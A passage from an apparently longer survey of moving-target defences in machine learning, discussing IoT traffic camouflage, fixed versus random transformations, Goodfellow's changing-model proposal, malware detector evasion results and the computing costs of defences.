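Worae and colleagues also updated two neural networks step by step as defended traffic came in. On CIC-IoT-2022, their average score rose from 0.821 to 0.898 after about a third of that traffic, or roughly four hours, and then hardly changed. On IoT Sentinel, it rose unevenly from 0.731 to 0.771. On UNSW, it rose only from 0.793 to 0.807, because the defence had barely affected the two networks on that dataset.

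The defence changes only the size, timing and packaging of the data. Attackers who trained on defended traffic and could also use information such as protocols and port numbers scored 0.918, 0.898 and 0.958, about the same as without any defence. Like the website classifier that ignored timing, these attackers could rely on features that the defence did not change.

### Fixed and random changes

If a defender's change is fixed and public, an attacker needs no new labels to retrain. They can apply the same change to all their old labelled recordings and use them as training data for the new target, as Etim and colleagues' retrained attackers did.

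If the change is fixed but secret, the attacker must identify it. Suppose there are a million possible changes, and the attacker can prepare a model for each. If the right model makes no mistakes and each wrong one is right at most half the time, the chance that any wrong model labels 25 examples all correctly is at most 3 percent. With far more possible changes, the attacker would run out of computing time before running out of labelled examples. They could then train a new model directly on labelled examples of the changed traffic, as after any other shift.

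A defender who draws a new random change for every input takes away both shortcuts. The attacker then has to learn the whole distribution of changed inputs, which usually takes more examples. But once the attacker has learned it, a fresh draw from the same distribution is another example from the target domain. This explains why a new random run restored no protection in the last column of the table above.

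Randomness gives lasting protection only if it makes different inputs look alike. Suppose one device sends 100-byte packets and another sends equally many 200-byte packets. If the defender adds 50 bytes to every packet, the attacker learns the new sizes and makes no mistakes. If the defender instead adds a random amount between 0 and 200 bytes, the first device's packets range from 100 to 300 bytes and the second's from 200 to 400. Half of all packets fall in the shared range, where the attacker can only guess, so any rule will misidentify at least 25 percent of packets on average.

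That limit applies to a single packet. An attacker who sees ten packets from the same device has to guess only if all ten fall in the shared range, which happens about once in a thousand times. A defender who pads every packet to 200 bytes makes the devices indistinguishable by size, however many packets the attacker sees. This change is fixed and public, and it adds only 50 bytes per packet on average, compared with 100 for the random one. The amount of information a change removes matters most, and a random change doesn't necessarily remove more than a fixed one.

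Worae and colleagues' comparison of a fixed transformation with a random choice among the permitted ones supports this:

| Collection | Fixed, clean-trained attackers | Random, clean-trained attackers | Fixed, retrained attackers | Random, retrained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.916 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.665 | 0.790 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| UNSW | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.796 |

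Before retraining, the fixed transformation protected better than randomised ones because Worae and colleagues had picked the most effective transformation. After retraining, there was hardly any difference. Etim and colleagues expect a randomised version of their own defence to resist retraining better. That may be true for their chip, but Worae and colleagues' results give no general reason to expect it.

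### Models that keep changing

A moving target can also help when the defender owns the model and the attacker chooses its inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that any fixed model is then a "sitting duck". Most work on such attacks drops the assumption that training and test inputs have the same distribution. Goodfellow also drops the assumption that test inputs are independent of each other, because an attacker who has found one mistake can repeat it.

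Suppose a classifier has an error of 2 percent and an attacker may submit 10,000 inputs. Finding the first mistake takes 50 tries on average. If the attacker then keeps submitting that input, the classifier is wrong on about 99.5 percent of the 10,000 inputs. To keep that share at 5 percent, the classifier's ordinary error would have to be about 0.01 percent, which may be impossible for many tasks. Random outputs don't solve the problem if their probabilities stay fixed, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

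Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model remembers every input and refuses to classify it a second time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input that fooled it. He presents this as an illustration, not a practical defence. Many people may legitimately submit the same email to a spam filter, the model would still classify a slightly altered copy, and an attacker with their own copy of the model could collect many different mistakes in advance. He is fairly confident that successful defences will need changing models, but doubts that change alone will be enough.

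Later results don't test his proposal directly, but they support his doubt more than his hope. The camouflage for household devices kept changing, but the changes always came from the same distribution, so retrained attackers did equally well on a new run. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that its operators adapt to new malware every month. An attacker with full access to the detector evaded it in 100 percent of cases, and one who could only submit programs and see their scores evaded it in 13 percent.

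Monthly changes don't help against an attacker who has access to the current version. Goodfellow had hoped that unpredictable changes would protect a model from an attacker who has a full description of an earlier version. Neither study tested that case.

### How long a change helps

Even a change that an attacker can learn completely gives the defender some time. Let R be the number of days the attacker needs to notice the change, collect and label new data, and retrain, and let C be the number of days between changes. The attacker then has an up-to-date model for at most this share of the time:

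1 − R/C

If the attacker takes 3 days to retrain (R = 3) and the defender changes the target every 10 days (C = 10), the attacker has an up-to-date model 70 percent of the time. This falls to 40 percent if the defender changes the target every 5 days. If the defender changes it every 3 days or more often, the attacker never has an up-to-date model.

An out-of-date model may still be quite accurate. On CIC-IoT-2022, attackers scored 0.796 before retraining and 0.925 afterwards. If every new change worked as well as the first, changing every 10 days would lower the attackers' average score from 0.925 to about 0.89, and every 5 days to about 0.85.

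The formula also applies only when every change is new to the attacker. A defender who alternates between a few patterns gains time only in the first round, because the attacker can keep a model for each pattern or train one model on all of them. For example, once striped trucks are common, they will turn up in the drones' training data, according to Infobae.

If the task gets no harder, each change at worst makes the attacker retrain from scratch. At the earlier figure of 400,000 labels, an attacker facing a change every 10 days needs at most 40,000 labels a day on average. But those labels can be slow to get, since nobody can photograph trucks in a new pattern before the pattern appears. Gradual change instead keeps the attacker's error above the floor for drifting targets, but may never make the model completely out of date.

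The delay helps the defender only if the attacker has to act immediately. A drone has to recognise a truck while the truck is in view, so a classifier that learns the pattern three days later is too late for that truck. But an observer of household traffic can record it, retrain, and then classify the recordings with the new model, so the three-day delay does not protect that traffic.

Changing the target can't undo earlier harm either. If the observer has already found out that a household owns a certain camera, camouflaging the camera's later traffic doesn't erase that knowledge. The same is true of images that a spy on a shared chip has already identified.

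### What it costs the defender

Each change also has a drawback for the defender. Worae and colleagues' camouflage added 5 to 7 percent to the devices' traffic. A stronger setting lowered the scores of attackers trained on clean traffic to between 0.518 and 0.644 but added 10 to 14 percent to the traffic. Striped paint makes a truck easier for people to see. Etim and colleagues' largest pixel change left most of the defender's classifiers nearly useless.

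Many defenders also rely on learned models, which need retraining when attackers change their behaviour. Li and colleagues describe this problem for malware detection, where hundreds of thousands of new samples appear every day. Experts label a sample by taking the program apart or running it in an isolated environment, and neither method is fast enough to label them all. The detector in the study therefore aligns the features of old, labelled malware with those of new malware, of which only a few samples are labelled. This method carries the risks of feature alignment described earlier, although the few new labels should reduce them.

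Making this detector harder to evade takes more computing and can make it miss more ordinary malware. Li and colleagues trained it further on examples of attacks, which cut the success rate to as little as 3.2 percent for attackers with full access to the detector. For attackers who could only query it, training on altered versions of new malware cut the success rate from 13 to 5.1 percent. Adding altered versions of old malware cut it to 3.2 percent, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 32 to 44 percent and training took 76.8 times as much computing. At that rate, a monthly update that took an hour would take more than three days.

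Defending against one kind of attack also did not protect against the other. The full-access attack is less realistic because it changes the numbers that describe a program rather than the program itself, and a working program with those numbers may not exist.

Defenders can reduce how much they must retrain by separating what an attacker can change from what stays the same. In *CyberWorld*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a program that learns to defend a simulated computer network by placing decoy machines where an intruder is likely to go. The program must relearn a defence fitted to one intruder's strategy when that strategy changes, but the network's protocols and services stay the same. Masukawa and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict how the network behaves, and the program practised inside that model.

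Their program overtook a simple comparison defence after 3,600 to 15,800 steps in the simulated network against each of four intruder strategies. A standard method without such a model needed 2.3 to 3.1 million steps to do the same, or failed to do so within its limit of 3.2 million. These figures measure how fast the program learns to counter a given strategy, not how much of that learning remains useful when an intruder switches strategies. The program's results at the end of training also varied with how it represented the network, so fast learning didn't guarantee a stable defence.
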